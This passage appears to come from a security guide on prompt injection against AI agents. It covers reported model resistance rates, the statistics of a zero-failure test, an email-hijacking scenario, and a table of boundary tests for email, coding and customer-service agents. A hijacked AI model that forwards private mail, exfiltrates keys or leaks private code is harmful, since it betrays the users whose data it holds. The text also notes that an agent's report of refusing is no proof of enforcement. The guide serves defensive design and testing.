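Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, resisted adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests about as well as Anthropic's largest models. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating graphical interfaces. A designer who uses a cheap quarantined model should therefore check that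 model's results rather than those of the best model in the family.

A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If a fraction *p* of all scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen scenarios would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *n* = 129, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so the test is consistent with about one vulnerable scenario in 43, even if the 129 scenarios are typical of what attackers will try. The results for forged facts show that they may not be typical.

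A designer can relax safeguards more when a successful attack would do less harm. Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 users of the same assistant and each email has a 0.2% chance of working, the rate for a single attempt against Opus 5. About 20 assistants will be hijacked. If the hijacked assistants can only put a message in the wrong folder, the harm is minor and the designer could reasonably drop the approval prompt for moving mail. But the attacker could steal private mail from 20 mailboxes if the assistants can send it to anyone.

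If a model resists prompt injection, a designer can remove some approval prompts for actions that are easy to undo, or turn off a filter that rejects too many legitimate documents. The limits on credentials, private data, network access and refunds should stay, because a malicious software package, for example, can steal a password without deceiving the model.

A low injection rate also gives little assurance when the user is the attacker, as can happen with a customer-service bot. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's coding and computer-use tests. A shop that uses such a bot still needs code to decide who gets a refund.

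### A test list for each application

The most direct way to test a boundary is to leave the model out. A tester writes a short script that makes the forbidden tool call, as a fully hijacked model might, and checks whether the software stops it. The result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injection. The tester should also make a similar call that is permitted, because if the tool is broken, both calls will fail.

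The log entry has to come from the software that enforces the boundary. If the only evidence is the agent's report that it refused, the model may have refused this time without any boundary in place. The table gives one test for each application, using invented data and test accounts.

| Application | Forbidden outcome | Boundary that should stop it | Log entry that proves it did |
|---|---|---|---|
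| Email assistant | Marco receives Priya's sales figures without Alex's approval | The confidentiality check before sending | Email to Marco held for approval; only Alex may read the contents |
| Coding agent on a developer's computer | A project's test program sends a fake SSH key to an unknown server | The sandbox's network allowlist | Connection from the test program refused; server not on the allowlist |
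| Coding agent that reads public issues | Text from a private repository appears in a public comment | An access token limited to the public repository | Request to read the private repository refused; token does not cover it |
| Customer-service bot | Customer 1041 sees another customer's order | The ownership check in the order lookup | Lookup refused; no order with that number belongs to customer 1041 |

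These tests check only the routes that the designer thought of. People who know the agent's design also need to test the whole agent, and they should be free to look for other routes. In the email test, they might try to get the figures out through an image or a calendar invitation. The designer can add any new route they find to the list.

The designer should repeat the tests after any change to the model, tools or permissions, and on a regular schedule, because a boundary can fail even when nobody has changed the agent. Salesforce's list of approved sites failed this way when the registration of a domain on the list expired.
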